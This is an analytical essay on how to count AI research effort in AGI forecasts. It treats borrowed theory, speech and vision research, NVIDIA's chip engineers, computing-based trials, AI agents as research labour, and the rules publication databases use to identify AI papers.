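Suppose, for illustration, that S grows by 4.3% a year and σ is 0.5. The productivity of AI researchers then rises by about 2.1% a year, and the number of trials per year rises from 10.5 to 12.6. If nothing else changes, the probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 8.0% to 8.9%. But other ambitious technologies also borrowed theory, as aircraft designers did from mathematics and physics, so the record behind Davidson's 1/300 already includes the benefit. If an ordinary field gains as much from outside theory as AI does, an ordinary year also contains more trials, and 1/300 a year converts to about 1/1,900 per trial instead of 1/1,270. The probability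 then falls to 6.9%.

Nobody has measured S or σ, so these figures only show the direction of each effect. A forecaster who leaves out borrowed theory implicitly assumes that it made little difference to productivity growth in AI or in the projects compared with it. A forecaster who adds it only for AI needs evidence that AI researchers borrowed more than the builders of other technologies.

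## Computer vision and speech recognition

An AGI would have to understand speech and images, so people who worked on these abilities were working on part of AGI, whether or not they cared about the rest of it. Many did not consider themselves AI researchers. They had trained in signal processing, the branch of engineering that deals with sounds, images and other measurements, and wanted to build products such as dictation machines.

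*Machine Recognition of Human Language*, a 1965 survey for electrical engineers, lists the journals that published most speech research. These covered acoustics, linguistics, experimental psychology and hearing, so counting only work labelled AI in 1965 would miss nearly all speech research. The purpose rule is harder to apply because researchers had different goals. A Bell Laboratories paper, *Implications of an Early Experiment in Speech Understanding* (1989), distinguishes transcription, which turns speech into text without regard for meaning, from understanding, which turns speech into an appropriate action such as a correct answer. Understanding sounds more like AI, but the paper adds that transcription may be impossible without it.

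### Pierce's letter

John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories, had made the same point twenty years earlier. He had chaired the committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation, and in 1969 he criticized speech recognition research in a letter to an acoustics journal. He wrote that most people in the field behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers", who built elaborate systems that failed in obscure ways and taught nobody anything. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of an IBM speech researcher, quotes the letter at length.

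Pierce's technical argument was that people hear much less than they think and guess the rest. Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, summarises Pierce's example of a noisy train, where native speakers can follow a conversation that fluent foreigners cannot. Pierce concluded that a typewriter able to take dictation from anyone on any subject would need "an intelligence and a knowledge of language comparable to those of a native speaker".

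If Pierce was right, anyone trying to build such a typewriter was attempting something close to AGI, and the work should count even under a strict purpose rule. Later events did not support him. Liberman wrote in 2010 that many small improvements had made speech recognition workable in many applications, even though no machine at the time had anything like a native speaker's intelligence.

Bell Laboratories stopped its speech recognition research for several years, until Fumitada Itakura, a visitor from the Japanese telephone company NTT, restarted it. Liberman says Pierce's two interventions halted most American research on translation and speech recognition. That is probably too strong for speech, because the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, began a large speech programme two years after Pierce's letter.

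### The ARPA programme and the IBM group

ARPA's speech-understanding programme began in 1971, with Allen Newell and J. C. R. Licklider as its main supporters. They wanted systems that could handle connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and errors of meaning in fewer than 10% of sentences, within about five years. *Speech Understanding Systems* (1976), a report by the contractor Bolt Beranek and Newman, lists a two-year contract worth $1,041,261. At an assumed $50,000 per researcher-year, that would pay for about ten people for two years. Five teams of that size working for five years would add 250 researcher-years.

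Much of this work counts under the label rule. Newell was a founder of symbolic AI, and *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, presented Carnegie Mellon's program as both a speech system and a general framework for getting independent processes to solve problems together.

IBM started a speech recognition group in 1972. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek (2009) recalls that the company feared computers would become so powerful that customers would stop needing better ones, and that somebody suggested speech recognition because it would use a great deal of computing. Frederick Jelinek, who soon took over the group, was an information theorist, and only four of its early members knew anything about speech.

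The group treated recognition as a problem of probability. Given a recording A, the program looks for the sequence of words W that makes this product largest:

P(A | W) × P(W)

A speech recognition program can score a candidate phrase by multiplying the probability of the recorded sound, if the speaker said those words, by the probability that anyone would say them. Suppose the sound fits "the male arrived" slightly better than "the mail arrived", with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, but "the mail arrived" is six times as likely in ordinary English, at 0.003 against 0.0005. The products are 0.00025 for "male" and 0.0012 for "mail", so the program writes "mail".

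IBM's researchers called the part that estimates P(W) a language model. At first they used simple artificial grammars, and from about 1978 they used a collection of IBM's internal correspondence. They assumed that each word depends only on the two before it and counted three-word sequences. If "the mail" occurs 1,000 times and "arrived" follows it 20 times, the estimated probability of "arrived" after "the mail" is 0.02.

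Many valid three-word sequences never occur in the collection, and giving them a probability of zero would guarantee an error whenever somebody spoke one. The group therefore took a weighted average of the frequencies of the three-word sequence, its last two words, and its last word alone. If "vanished" never follows "the mail", but follows "mail" with frequency 0.001 and makes up 0.0001 of all words, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give a probability of 0.00031.

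This averaging also weakens an argument that had turned many linguists against statistics. In 1957 Noam Chomsky wrote that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and that the same words in reverse order are not. He argued that a statistical model must treat both as equally remote from English, since neither had ever occurred. But a model that uses shorter sequences and other regularities can give different probabilities to sentences that were not in its training data.

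Today's large language models make the same kind of prediction, but they use a neural network instead of a table of counts and thousands of preceding words instead of two. The IBM group also introduced perplexity, which researchers still use to score such models. It is roughly the number of equally likely words the model has to choose from at each point. Claude Shannon treated language as a sequence of probabilities in his 1948 work, so some of the credit belongs to information theory.

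Jelinek's group was not labeled AI, and it also chose to stay outside the field. In 1987 it applied the same formula to translating French into English, and a conference reviewer rejected the first results with the comment "The crude force of computers is not science". Ney (2012), in *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*, writes that the translation project began "in opposition to linguistics and artificial intelligence". The label and purpose rules therefore exclude a group with one of the strongest claims to inclusion under the ancestry rule. Jelinek names 14 people who worked in the group in its first years. If 12 worked full time from 1973 to 1990, they contributed about 220 researcher-years, a little under 1% of the 24,400 estimated earlier for work called AI up to 1990.

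### Vision from 1966 to 2012

Computer vision began much closer to AI. In *The Summer Vision Project*, Papert (1966) assigned the summer workers of MIT's AI group to build "a significant part of a visual system". The program would divide a picture into likely objects and background, describe the regions, and then name the objects. It was to handle balls, bricks and cylinders against a plain background in July, and harder objects such as cigarette packs, tools and cups in August.

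The memo is more modest than people often suggest when they cite it as proof that early AI researchers thought vision was a summer's work, though its goal of naming everyday objects by September was still wildly ambitious. It assigns tasks to 11 people, who would have contributed about 1.8 researcher-years in two months. One of them, Leslie Lamport, later a prominent computer scientist, says in *Summer Vision Programs* that the document describing his programs is "of no technical interest". Vision stayed on the laboratory's agenda, and *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1972) lists it first among "vision, language, and other problems of intelligence".

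The MIT programs relied on hand-written rules. Modern vision systems draw more on Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron of 1980, the origin of convolutional networks. In these networks, a unit takes input from one small patch of the image and responds to one feature, such as a short edge. Copies of the unit with identical weights cover every other position, so the network can detect the edge anywhere. Units in the next layer respond if any of several neighbouring copies does, so small shifts in the feature's position don't disrupt recognition. Later layers repeat the process with larger patterns.

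Sharing weights also makes the network much smaller. Connecting every point of a 200 × 200 image to every unit in a layer of the same size needs 1.6 billion weights. A 5 × 5 patch with shared weights needs 25 weights for each feature. Fukushima did not train his network with backpropagation, but in 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Laboratories used it to train a similar network to read handwritten postcodes.

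Deep learning became the dominant method in computer vision after the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network with about 60 million weights. The correct category was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry. Within a few years nearly all the leading entries used convolutional networks. Also in 2012, researchers from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM reported that deep networks were outperforming the older statistical models of speech sounds.

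### The 2014 count

Muehlhauser and Sinick tried to measure the effect of including these fields. They used Microsoft Academic Search, a database that had separate headings for artificial intelligence, computer vision, natural language and speech, and machine learning and pattern recognition. They compared the AI heading alone, and then all four headings together, with computer science as a whole.

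| Measure | Computer science | AI heading alone | All four headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications, 2005–2010 | 100% | about 10% | about 20% |
| Authors | 1.6 million | 0.26 million (16%) | 39% |
| Journals | 1,360 | 106 (8%) | 172 (13%) |
| "Top conferences" | 3,519 | 361 (10%) | 561 (16%) |
| Organisations | 11,338 | 7,125 (63%) | 21,802 (192%) |

The larger totals count some people and papers more than once. An author who publishes on both vision and machine learning appears under both headings, so the true share of authors is between 16% and 39%. Double counting may also help explain why the figures include almost twice as many AI organisations as computer science organisations, since a university active in all four subjects could be counted four times. Muehlhauser and Sinick call the organisation figures puzzling and give them little weight.

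Most of their other measures put AI at around 10% of computer science. AI's share of the National Science Foundation's 2011 computer science funding was 9%, if the three programmes in the relevant division received equal amounts. AI also accounted for six of 46 Turing Awards, the main prize in computer science. One of those six was shared by Raj Reddy, who led Carnegie Mellon's speech research, so even this narrow count includes some speech work. A Google Scholar search gave 30%, which matches their figures for 2011 to 2013, but their figures for all years give 65%.

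They had no good estimate of growth in the number of researchers, so they offered three substitutes. AI publications, which had at least doubled every five years until 1995, grew by about 50% every five years from 1995 to 2010, or roughly 8% a year. Publications in machine learning and pattern recognition grew similarly. The National Science Foundation's budget for intelligent systems rose by 530% between 1996 and 2011, or 13% a year, including a 60% jump in 2003. The number of researchers of all kinds in wealthy countries grew by only 3.3% a year between 1995 and 2005.

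The publication figures imply that annual output rose at least 216-fold between 1965 and 2010. Davidson's steady growth of 11% a year would give a 110-fold rise, so his rate may be too low for that period. Muehlhauser and Sinick call their work "quick and dirty". They warn that it measures the quantity of research much better than its quality, and that they did not look at funders outside the United States.

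AI made up about 10% of publications, and the four headings together about 20%, in every five-year period checked back to 1990. The neighbouring fields therefore grew at about the same rate as AI. Including them may double the number of researcher-years, but it hardly changes the number of 1% increases since 1990.

### Newer counts

More recent counts include vision and language research in AI. *The state of global AI research*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, covers about 1.2 million articles from 2017 to 2022 with English titles or abstracts. The Observatory has also published country figures for 2019 to 2024. Dividing China's article count by its share of the world's articles gives approximate world totals for this later period.

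| Subject | Articles, 2017–2022 | Share of AI | Growth, 2017–2022 | Articles, 2019–2024 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 1.2 million | 100% | 121% | 1.8 million |
| Computer vision | 400,000 | 32% | 121% | 570,000 |
| Robotics | 185,000 | 15% | 54% | not calculated |
| Language processing | 135,000 | 11% | 104% | 190,000 |

Growth of 121% in five years is about 17% a year, twice the rate Muehlhauser and Sinick found for 1995 to 2010. In that earlier period, vision kept pace with AI as a whole, and language grew slightly more slowly. Between 2019 and 2024, both grew more slowly than AI as a whole in China and the United States, the two countries with the most output. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, Chinese output grew by 119% for all AI, 101% for vision and 71% for language. American output grew by 35%, 25% and 17%.

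Large language models are the exception, with more than 130,000 articles between 2019 and 2024 and growth of 886%, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. A reviewer dismissed the approach as unscientific in 1988, and it now accounts for about 7% of AI articles.

Vision has a much larger share in Stanford University's AI Index. *Machine Learning Dominates AI Research* (2025), the bank MUFG's summary of the index, puts machine learning at 75.7% of AI publications, vision at 47.2%, pattern recognition at 25.9% and language at 17.1%. These add up to 166% because a paper can belong to several subjects. The gap between 32% and 47% for vision probably comes from how the two databases sort papers. A forecaster who left vision out of a modern count would miss 32% to 47% of AI publications.

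### When the fields joined AI

There is no single year when computer vision and speech recognition became part of AI. MIT's AI group was working on vision by 1966, but by 1973 the main AI conference was refusing papers on pattern recognition. In the 1970s, ARPA's speech contractors worked largely within AI, while IBM's group opposed it. As late as 2009, *Research Developments and Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 1* described speech recognition as a major interest of the signal-processing and language-technology communities. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) lists both computer vision and the processing of spoken and written language as parts of AI.

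The best single start date for counting vision and speech research is 2012, when the same kind of neural network began to outperform other methods in both fields. Researchers could then use designs from one field in the other, as they later did with the transformer, which its inventors built for translation. But counting only work done after 2012, on the ground that earlier vision and speech researchers belonged to separate fields, would leave out the IBM group and Fukushima, whose work is a large part of the reason for counting these fields at all.

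One can test the choice with Davidson's assumptions of 90 researcher-years by 1956 and growth of 11% a year. The test also assumes that vision, speech and the other neighbouring fields together received as much research effort as AI in every year, as the 2014 publication shares suggest for the period since 1990.

- If they count throughout, including work before 1956, both the starting and final totals double. There are still 671 failed trials by the end of 2020, and the probability of AGI by 2036 stays at 8.0%.
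- If they count from 1956 but had done nothing earlier, there are 741 failed trials and the probability is 7.7%.
- If only their work after 2012 counts, there are 716 failed trials. The probability is 8.7%, because the total leaves out decades of their work and so grows by a larger factor before 2036.

Counting computer vision and speech recognition throughout is the most defensible choice. A well-informed person in 1970 would have expected research on seeing and hearing to help build a general intelligence, since the MIT laboratory treated vision as a problem of intelligence and even Pierce thought that general speech recognition required general intelligence. Counting both fields throughout also avoids a sudden jump in estimated effort in a year when the same people kept doing much the same work.

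A forecaster might still give only partial credit to researchers who applied known methods to a product, and computer vision has many of them. Clark's *Computer vision research feeds surveillance tech as patent links spike 5×* reports on a *Nature* study which found that the number of vision papers linked to surveillance patents rose more than fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. But the same discount would also have to apply to the rest of AI, where the Emerging Technology Observatory finds that about a tenth of recent articles concern medicine. Under Davidson's assumptions, halving the credit for all AI research after 2012 would reduce the number of failed trials from 671 to 638 and the probability from 8.0% to 6.8%.

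## Whether chip engineers and AI agents count as research labour

Chip engineers are harder to classify as AI researchers than people who worked on vision and speech, who were at least building abilities that an AGI would need. The engineers who designed graphics cards in the early 2000s were trying to make video games look better, but the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition was trained on later cards of the same kind. Counting researchers becomes harder again when AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, take over some of the work from people. In both cases, a count of AI researchers leaves out the contribution of computing power.

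### Why a games chip suits neural networks

A graphics processor (GPU) does a very large number of simple calculations at once. A game needs this because it must keep working out where each corner of each object appears on the screen. To rotate a point, the chip multiplies its three coordinates by fixed numbers and adds the results:

new x = a · x + b · y + c · z

The same a, b and c apply to every point in the object, and no point depends on another, so thousands of processing cores can share the work. Each unit in a neural network computes its weighted total in the same way, and units in the same layer don't depend on each other either. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units needs a million multiplications, and a GPU can do many of them at the same time.

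NVIDIA, an American company founded in 1993, gives its own dates for its history in its *2026 Annual Review* (2026). It claims to have invented the GPU in 1999 and says this spurred the market for PC games. In 2006 it introduced CUDA, software that lets programmers use a GPU for calculations other than graphics, and the first full release followed in 2007. Before CUDA, a scientist who wanted to use a GPU usually had to write the calculation as a drawing task. NVIDIA calls the 2012 ImageNet result the "Big Bang" moment of AI, and in 2017 it introduced its first GPU with Tensor Cores, circuits for the arithmetic of neural networks.

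An engineer who improved gaming graphics cards in 2005 counts as a full researcher under the ancestry rule but not at all under the purpose and label rules. The test of what a well-informed person would have expected to help gives no clear answer. Early AI researchers expected faster computers to help them, but counting work on that basis would include the whole computer industry.

### Dividing one company's engineers

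NVIDIA has spent $76.7 billion on research and development since its founding, 52% of it in the three fiscal years through January 2026. *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements* reports that annual spending rose over those years from $8.7 billion to $12.9 billion and then $18.5 billion. In the quarter that ended in April 2026, NVIDIA spent another $6.3 billion, up from $4.0 billion a year earlier (NVIDIA, 2026).

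At an assumed $500,000 per engineer-year, $18.5 billion pays for 37,000 engineer-years and $76.7 billion for about 153,000. The conversion is rough because research budgets also cover equipment and prototypes, and engineers cost less in earlier decades. Under Davidson's assumption of steady growth, all AI research had totalled about 121,000 researcher-years by the end of 2025. Including all of one chip company's engineer-years would therefore more than double that total.

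One way to divide chip engineers between AI and other work is by revenue. In the year to January 2026, NVIDIA earned $193.7 billion of its $215.9 billion revenue from data centres and $16.0 billion from games, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). That would assign 90% of the year's engineers to AI. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, data centres made up $107.6 billion of the $115.8 billion NVIDIA reported, or 93%.

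Revenue is a poor guide to what engineers do. Between fiscal years 2024 and 2026, NVIDIA's revenue grew 3.5-fold while its research spending only doubled. Revenue also lags behind the work, so a revenue share would count almost none of the work of building CUDA for a market that barely existed in 2006. Revenue categories don't separate AI from other uses either. Data-centre customers also run scientific simulations and graphics, while NVIDIA's game cards now contain Tensor Cores and use neural networks to fill in parts of the picture. From its 2027 fiscal year, NVIDIA reports PCs and game consoles together with workstations, robots and cars, so a forecaster can no longer read the games share from the main figures.

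A more basic difficulty is that NVIDIA builds one architecture for all its markets, which it says lets it spread the cost of research across them. An engineer who makes the shared design faster is working on both games and AI. NVIDIA also credits the size of the games market with helping it move into AI, so even work that only gamers used helped pay for the later AI chips.

Another way is to count only work on chips designed for AI, which for NVIDIA would mean starting in 2017 with the first Tensor Cores. This excludes CUDA and the cards that trained AlexNet in 2012, although they are the main reason for counting GPU engineers. It also includes recent gaming cards, which have Tensor Cores. Counting nobody before 2012 is simpler, but it leaves out CUDA too and relies on hindsight about which competition entry mattered.

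These rules disagree sharply about the early engineers and much less about the total.

| Engineers included | Engineer-years to January 2026 | AI total with them added | Failed trials, 1956–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 121,000 | 724 |
| Revenue share | 92,000 | 213,000 | 781 |
| All work after a cut-off in 2012 or 2017 | 80,000–153,000 | 201,000–274,000 | 775–806 |
| All | 153,000 | 274,000 | 806 |

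The revenue-share row uses 90% for fiscal 2026, 88% for fiscal 2025, and a guess of 40% for all earlier years together. The cut-off row is a range whose minimum counts only the three latest years and whose maximum counts all of NVIDIA's spending. If a forecaster includes the engineers, the choice between these rules changes the trial count by at most about 30, or three years of AI research at its usual growth rate.

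### The research behind Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues estimated that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reported that this means research productivity in semiconductors has fallen by about 6.8% a year. Chip density kept growing at a roughly steady rate, so the number of researchers must have risen about as fast as their productivity fell.

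This growth rate is more useful to a forecaster than the 18-fold figure. Cumulative effort that grows by 6.8% a year produces 6.6 trials a year, compared with 10.5 for AI at 11%. If chip research dominated the combined total and had grown at 6.8% a year since 1956, the number of failures by the end of 2020 would drop from 671 to about 420, and with the same growth after 2020, the probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to about 6%. The estimate begins in the 1970s, so extending the rate back to 1956 is an assumption.

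Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* argues against measuring chip progress in doublings. It calculates that chips had become about 32 million times as dense as in 1970, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first. Each researcher therefore achieves far more in absolute terms than before, and the essay questions whether exponential models should always be the default.

The objection applies equally to Davidson's assumption that each 1% rise in AI technology has the same chance of producing AGI. Research productivity in chips has collapsed if progress means percentage gains and soared if it means absolute gains, and the data cannot settle which measure is right. Percentages are the consistent choice here, since the rest of the calculation uses them. But a forecaster who finds the absolute measure more natural for chips should explain why it would be wrong for AI.

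### Computing power as its own kind of trial

Davidson has another way to bring chips into the forecast, which doesn't require counting any engineers. He defines a trial as a 1% rise in the largest amount of computation used to train an AI system so far. He would have preferred the total computation used in AI research, but that is harder to measure and forecast. In the research equation, the growth of the largest training run takes the place of the number of researchers:

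dA/dt = δ · (dC/dt) · A^φ

C is the computation used in the largest training run to date, starting from what one dollar could buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of computation had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude, and training GPT-3, then the largest model, had cost about $4.6 million. Together these raised C by 17.7 orders of magnitude, or about 4,090 failed trials. Cheaper computing accounts for 62% of the trials and bigger budgets for the rest. A footnote in the same work gives the fall in price as 13.5 orders of magnitude, but Davidson's published probabilities match the figure of 11.

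A trial of this kind is much easier to achieve than a 1% rise in researcher-years, so it needs a lower first-trial probability. Davidson asks how many doublings of computation are as likely to produce AGI as one doubling of cumulative research effort. He bases his answer on an OpenAI analysis of ImageNet, which found that better methods cut the computation needed for the same performance 44-fold in seven years. That is 5.5 halvings, in a period when growth of 11% a year doubles cumulative effort about once. One doubling of effort is therefore equivalent to about 5.5 doublings of computation, which Davidson rounds to 5 in his preferred calculation.

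With 5 doublings, the first-trial probability falls from about 1/1,270 to 1/6,350. Davidson assumes that computing becomes another hundred times cheaper by 2036. If the largest training run then costs $100 million, there are about 770 more trials, and the working formula gives 770/(6,350 + 4,090 + 769), or 6.9%. If it costs $100 billion, the result is 12%. He weights the two cases equally, which gives 9.5%.

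His overall figure for computing trials is higher, at 15%, because he also uses comparisons with biology. One assumes a 50% chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain does in 30 years, which he puts at 10^24 operations. Another uses all the computation in animal nervous systems during evolution, which he puts at 10^41 operations. It starts counting failures only when a training run reaches the computation a brain performs in two weeks, so almost none of the earlier record counts against AGI. He calls these comparisons highly speculative.

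The exchange rate rests on only one image-sorting task over seven unusually productive years. Davidson notes that it may be too low, because researchers also contributed new designs that this measure of efficiency doesn't capture. It may also be too high, because researchers found the more efficient methods by running many experiments on GPUs, yet the calculation credits the whole gain to the researchers. Davidson concedes in his footnotes that the method is "not strictly allowed" in his framework, because someone isolated since 1956 would know nothing about ImageNet.

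He also assumes that research and computing can replace each other at a fixed rate, as in the formula

A = R^α · C^β

where R is cumulative research effort. The exchange rate is then α/β, although his footnote prints the ratio upside down. If a shortage of one input cannot be made up with more of the other, no single exchange rate exists. The choice matters a good deal. In the $100 million case, an exchange rate of 1 gives a 13% chance of AGI by 2036, and a rate of 10 gives 4.4%.

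### How the same work enters twice

Chip engineers make computing cheaper, which makes training runs larger, and the computing trials already reflect this. A forecaster who also includes the engineers in the number of researchers counts their work twice.

If a formula includes both research and computing, counting chip engineers as researchers counts their work twice. Suppose AI has 1,000 researcher-years behind it, and chip engineers spend 100 engineer-years on a design that halves the price of computing. The largest training run then doubles in size for the same money. At an exchange rate of 5.5 doublings of computing to one doubling of research effort, that is worth 0.18 of a doubling in research effort. Adding the 100 engineer-years to R gives another 0.14. The total is 0.32, nearly twice the right amount.

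Davidson makes separate forecasts from calendar years, researcher-years and computing, rather than combining the inputs in this way, and gives each forecast a 30% starting weight. If the researcher-year and computing forecasts both include chip progress, averaging them does not add that progress together. But 60% of the weight then depends on chip progress, even though the researcher-year forecast was supposed to represent the view that AI researchers are what matters.

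The result need not be too high. Chip research has grown more slowly than AI research, so adding all of it to the researcher count lowers that forecast, as the Moore's law example showed. It would also change the exchange rate between effort and computing. If cumulative effort including chip engineers grew at 6.8% a year, it would have increased by only two-thirds of a doubling during the seven ImageNet years, and a doubling of effort would be equivalent to 8.2 doublings of computing instead of 5.5. In the $100 million case, this would lower the probability from 6.9% to about 5%, even though that forecast was meant to avoid counting people.

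It makes sense to leave chip designers out of the researcher count whenever a forecast gives any weight to computing trials. A forecaster who uses only researcher-years has a better case for including them, because otherwise the forecast leaves out hardware entirely.

This still leaves some NVIDIA staff in the researcher count. More than half of its engineers work on software, and it also releases its own AI models, such as the Nemotron family. People who train models or write tools for designing neural networks are doing AI research in the ordinary sense, and the price of computing does not reflect most of what they achieve. It would therefore be better to divide the company by job than by revenue or date. If a quarter of the 37,000 people in the estimate for fiscal 2026 did such work, they would add about 9,000 researcher-years. The quarter is a guess, and outsiders would need a breakdown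 of staff by job to replace it.

### AI agents as research labour

AI agents make it harder to separate labour from computing. A researcher can ask an agent to write the code for an experiment, run it, fix the errors and plot the results, which might otherwise have taken a junior colleague a week. The agent runs on GPUs, so a laboratory can get more research done by buying more computing power.

NVIDIA calls coding agents the first major success of agents in business and says that AI now "does useful work". NVIDIA sells the chips that agents run on, and its claim is about companies in general, so it is weak evidence of how much agents contribute to AI research.

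A forecaster can ignore agents, count their hours, or count only how much they speed up human researchers. On Davidson's growth path, about 13,300 people do AI research in 2026, which adds 11% to the 121,000 researcher-years before it. The table uses three illustrative assumptions: each of these researchers runs two agents around the clock, a human working year is 2,000 hours, and agents make people 20% more productive.

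| Treatment of agents | Researcher-years added in 2026 | Trials in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 13,300 | 10.5 |
| Count their hours like human hours | 130,000 | 73 |
| Count a 20% speed-up | 16,000 | 12.5 |

Leaving AI agents out of the labour count keeps it consistent with earlier decades, when nobody counted compilers or search engines as researchers. Other ambitious projects also had labour-saving tools, so the first-trial probability already allows for some gain from them. This approach fails if agents help much more than earlier tools did, because the amount of research would then grow far faster while the number of people kept to its earlier trend.

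Counting hours has the opposite fault. If each researcher ran four agents instead of two, the year would contain 112 trials instead of 73, even if the extra agents only repeated the same failed experiment. An hour of an agent's time can be worth many human hours or none. A better measure would be the human time that the agents' successful work would have taken, minus the time people spent giving instructions and checking results. But someone would have to judge what counts as success, and many research tasks have no obvious standard.

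Counting an agent's hour as equal to a human researcher's also assumes much of what the forecast is about. Such an agent can already do one of the most demanding kinds of cognitive work as well as a person, and if it also costs no more, it meets the definition of AGI for that occupation. Davidson's isolated forecaster would learn far more about how close AGI is from the existence of such agents than from any number of researcher-years. A forecaster who believes they exist should use that directly as evidence about current systems, not fold it into the total of past effort.

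The speed-up is the best of the three measures if it is actually measured. The right way to measure it is to randomly assign people to do similar research tasks with or without agents, and time them until the work meets the same standard. Researchers' impressions of how much time they saved are a poor substitute, and a company that sells agents has a reason to prefer a high figure.

The share of research that agents do also doesn't measure how much they speed it up. Suppose a laboratory announces that agents lead a quarter of its research. If this takes no human time, the same people can finish the same research in three-quarters of the time, a speed-up of 1.33. If directing and checking the agents takes half as long as doing the work would have taken, the speed-up is only 1.14. It is lower still if the staff spend much of their time waiting for large training runs, which agents cannot shorten.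 Agents may also do work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand, which saves no staff time. The share can also rise without any change in the work if the laboratory adopts a looser definition of "lead".

The measure stops working once agents can do research with hardly any human involvement, because there is almost no human working time left to compare with. At that point the amount of research depends mainly on how many agents a laboratory can afford to run.

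Agents can also bring back the double counting. Davidson's computing trials cover only the largest training run, so they leave out the computation that agents use while working. NVIDIA says that this kind of use, known as inference, has overtaken training as the main workload in AI. Counting the speed-up from agents in the researcher total therefore adds something that the training figure misses. But larger training runs tend to produce more capable agents, and cheaper chips let developers both train larger models and run more agents. A better chip would then raise both counts, even if the forecaster had left out every chip engineer. The more research agents do, the less sense it makes to treat researcher-years and computing power as separate forecasts with 30% of the weight each.

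## How publication databases draw the line around AI

Nobody has kept a yearly record of how many people do AI research, so forecasters usually infer the number from published papers. Davidson took his growth rate of 11% a year from such a count. The databases used for these counts hold tens of millions of papers from every science, so users need a rule for picking out the ones about AI. The usual choices are a keyword search, a subject category, a list of conferences, or a classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples to separate AI papers from the rest).

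Precision and recall measure how well a rule works. Precision is the share of the selected papers that are about AI, and recall is the share of all AI papers that the rule selects. Calculating either one requires papers that people have already labelled, so both depend on what the labellers count as AI.

*Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares several rules for identifying AI papers. It applies them to 72.6 million publications from 2010 onwards and to two smaller test sets. One contains papers from 13 leading AI conferences, and the other comes from arXiv, a free online archive where authors label their papers by subject and volunteer editors check the labels.

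### Keyword search

To search by keyword, an analyst lists terms and counts every paper whose title or abstract contains at least one. The CSET researchers started with obvious terms such as "machine learning", looked at other terms in the same papers, and kept those that appeared mostly in relevant papers. Their final list of 104 English and 35 Chinese terms matched 2.5 million papers but missed half of the conference papers. On the arXiv papers, its precision was 79% and its recall was 62%.

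The list includes "image processing" and "speech recognition", so it brings in much of the work on vision and speech. Robotics papers come in only through narrower terms such as "human robot" and "autonomous vehicle". Statistics papers come in through terms such as "hierarchical model", which statisticians often use for work unrelated to AI.

The publisher Elsevier cut 800,000 candidate terms for identifying AI research down to 797 and asked outside specialists to comment. The specialists could not agree on a common set, according to *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text* (Dunham, Melot and Murdick, 2021).

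A broad list of search terms produces a very large total. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) searched Scopus, Elsevier's database, for 203 terms and found 5,193,154 papers from 2000 to 2024. The fourth most common term was "image processing", in 579,306 papers (11% of the total). That term covers any technique for sharpening, measuring or storing pictures, whether or not it uses machine learning. The list also includes "virtual reality" (192,361 papers) and "unmanned aerial vehicle" (107,212). It omits "language model", so a paper about language models counts only if it also uses another listed term, such as "deep learning".

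The count depends on the database as well as the list. Liu, Shapira and Yue (2021), in *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research*, searched two Web of Science journal indexes for "artificial intelligence" alone and found 24,807 records from all years up to February 2020. The same phrase matched 642,564 papers in the Scopus search, about 26 times as many, though Scopus also covers conference papers and that search ran five years later.

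Keyword searches also make AI research look more widespread than it is. *Artificial intelligence adoption in the physical sciences, natural sciences, life sciences* (Hajkowicz, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) used 214 phrases compiled by expert groups at the OECD. It found AI-related papers in 14% of 333 research fields in 1960, in more than half by 1972, and in over 98% recently. But a field counts no matter how small its share of AI-related papers. These papers made up only 0.02% of all publications in 1960 and 5.3% in 2017 to 2021. In veterinary research, they made up 1.1% in 2021. Some of the phrases also have older meanings, as when psychologists use "pattern recognition" for human perception.

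A keyword search cannot separate people who develop AI from people who use it. A vet who runs an existing program on X-ray images counts as much as the person who designed the program. Bianchini and colleagues tried to separate the two by using a language model to sort papers that acknowledged a supercomputing centre. In 2024 almost 15% of these papers applied AI to another subject and 4% tried to improve AI itself. Supercomputer users are mostly chemists, physicists and engineers, so the share of AI papers that try to improve AI is probably higher overall than in this sample.

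According to the United Nations University, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that AI-related papers in the natural sciences increased by 26% in 2025. In Jones's research equation, L covers people trying to improve the technology, so most of these papers' authors would not belong in it.

### Subject categories

Some databases assign subjects to papers. In the system that Schoeberl and colleagues tested, a program compares the text of each paper with descriptions of academic fields drawn from Wikipedia articles and the sources they cite. A paper counts as AI if "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" is among its three best-matching subfields. This rule counted more papers than any other method, 2.72 million, but found the smallest share of the conference papers, 44%.

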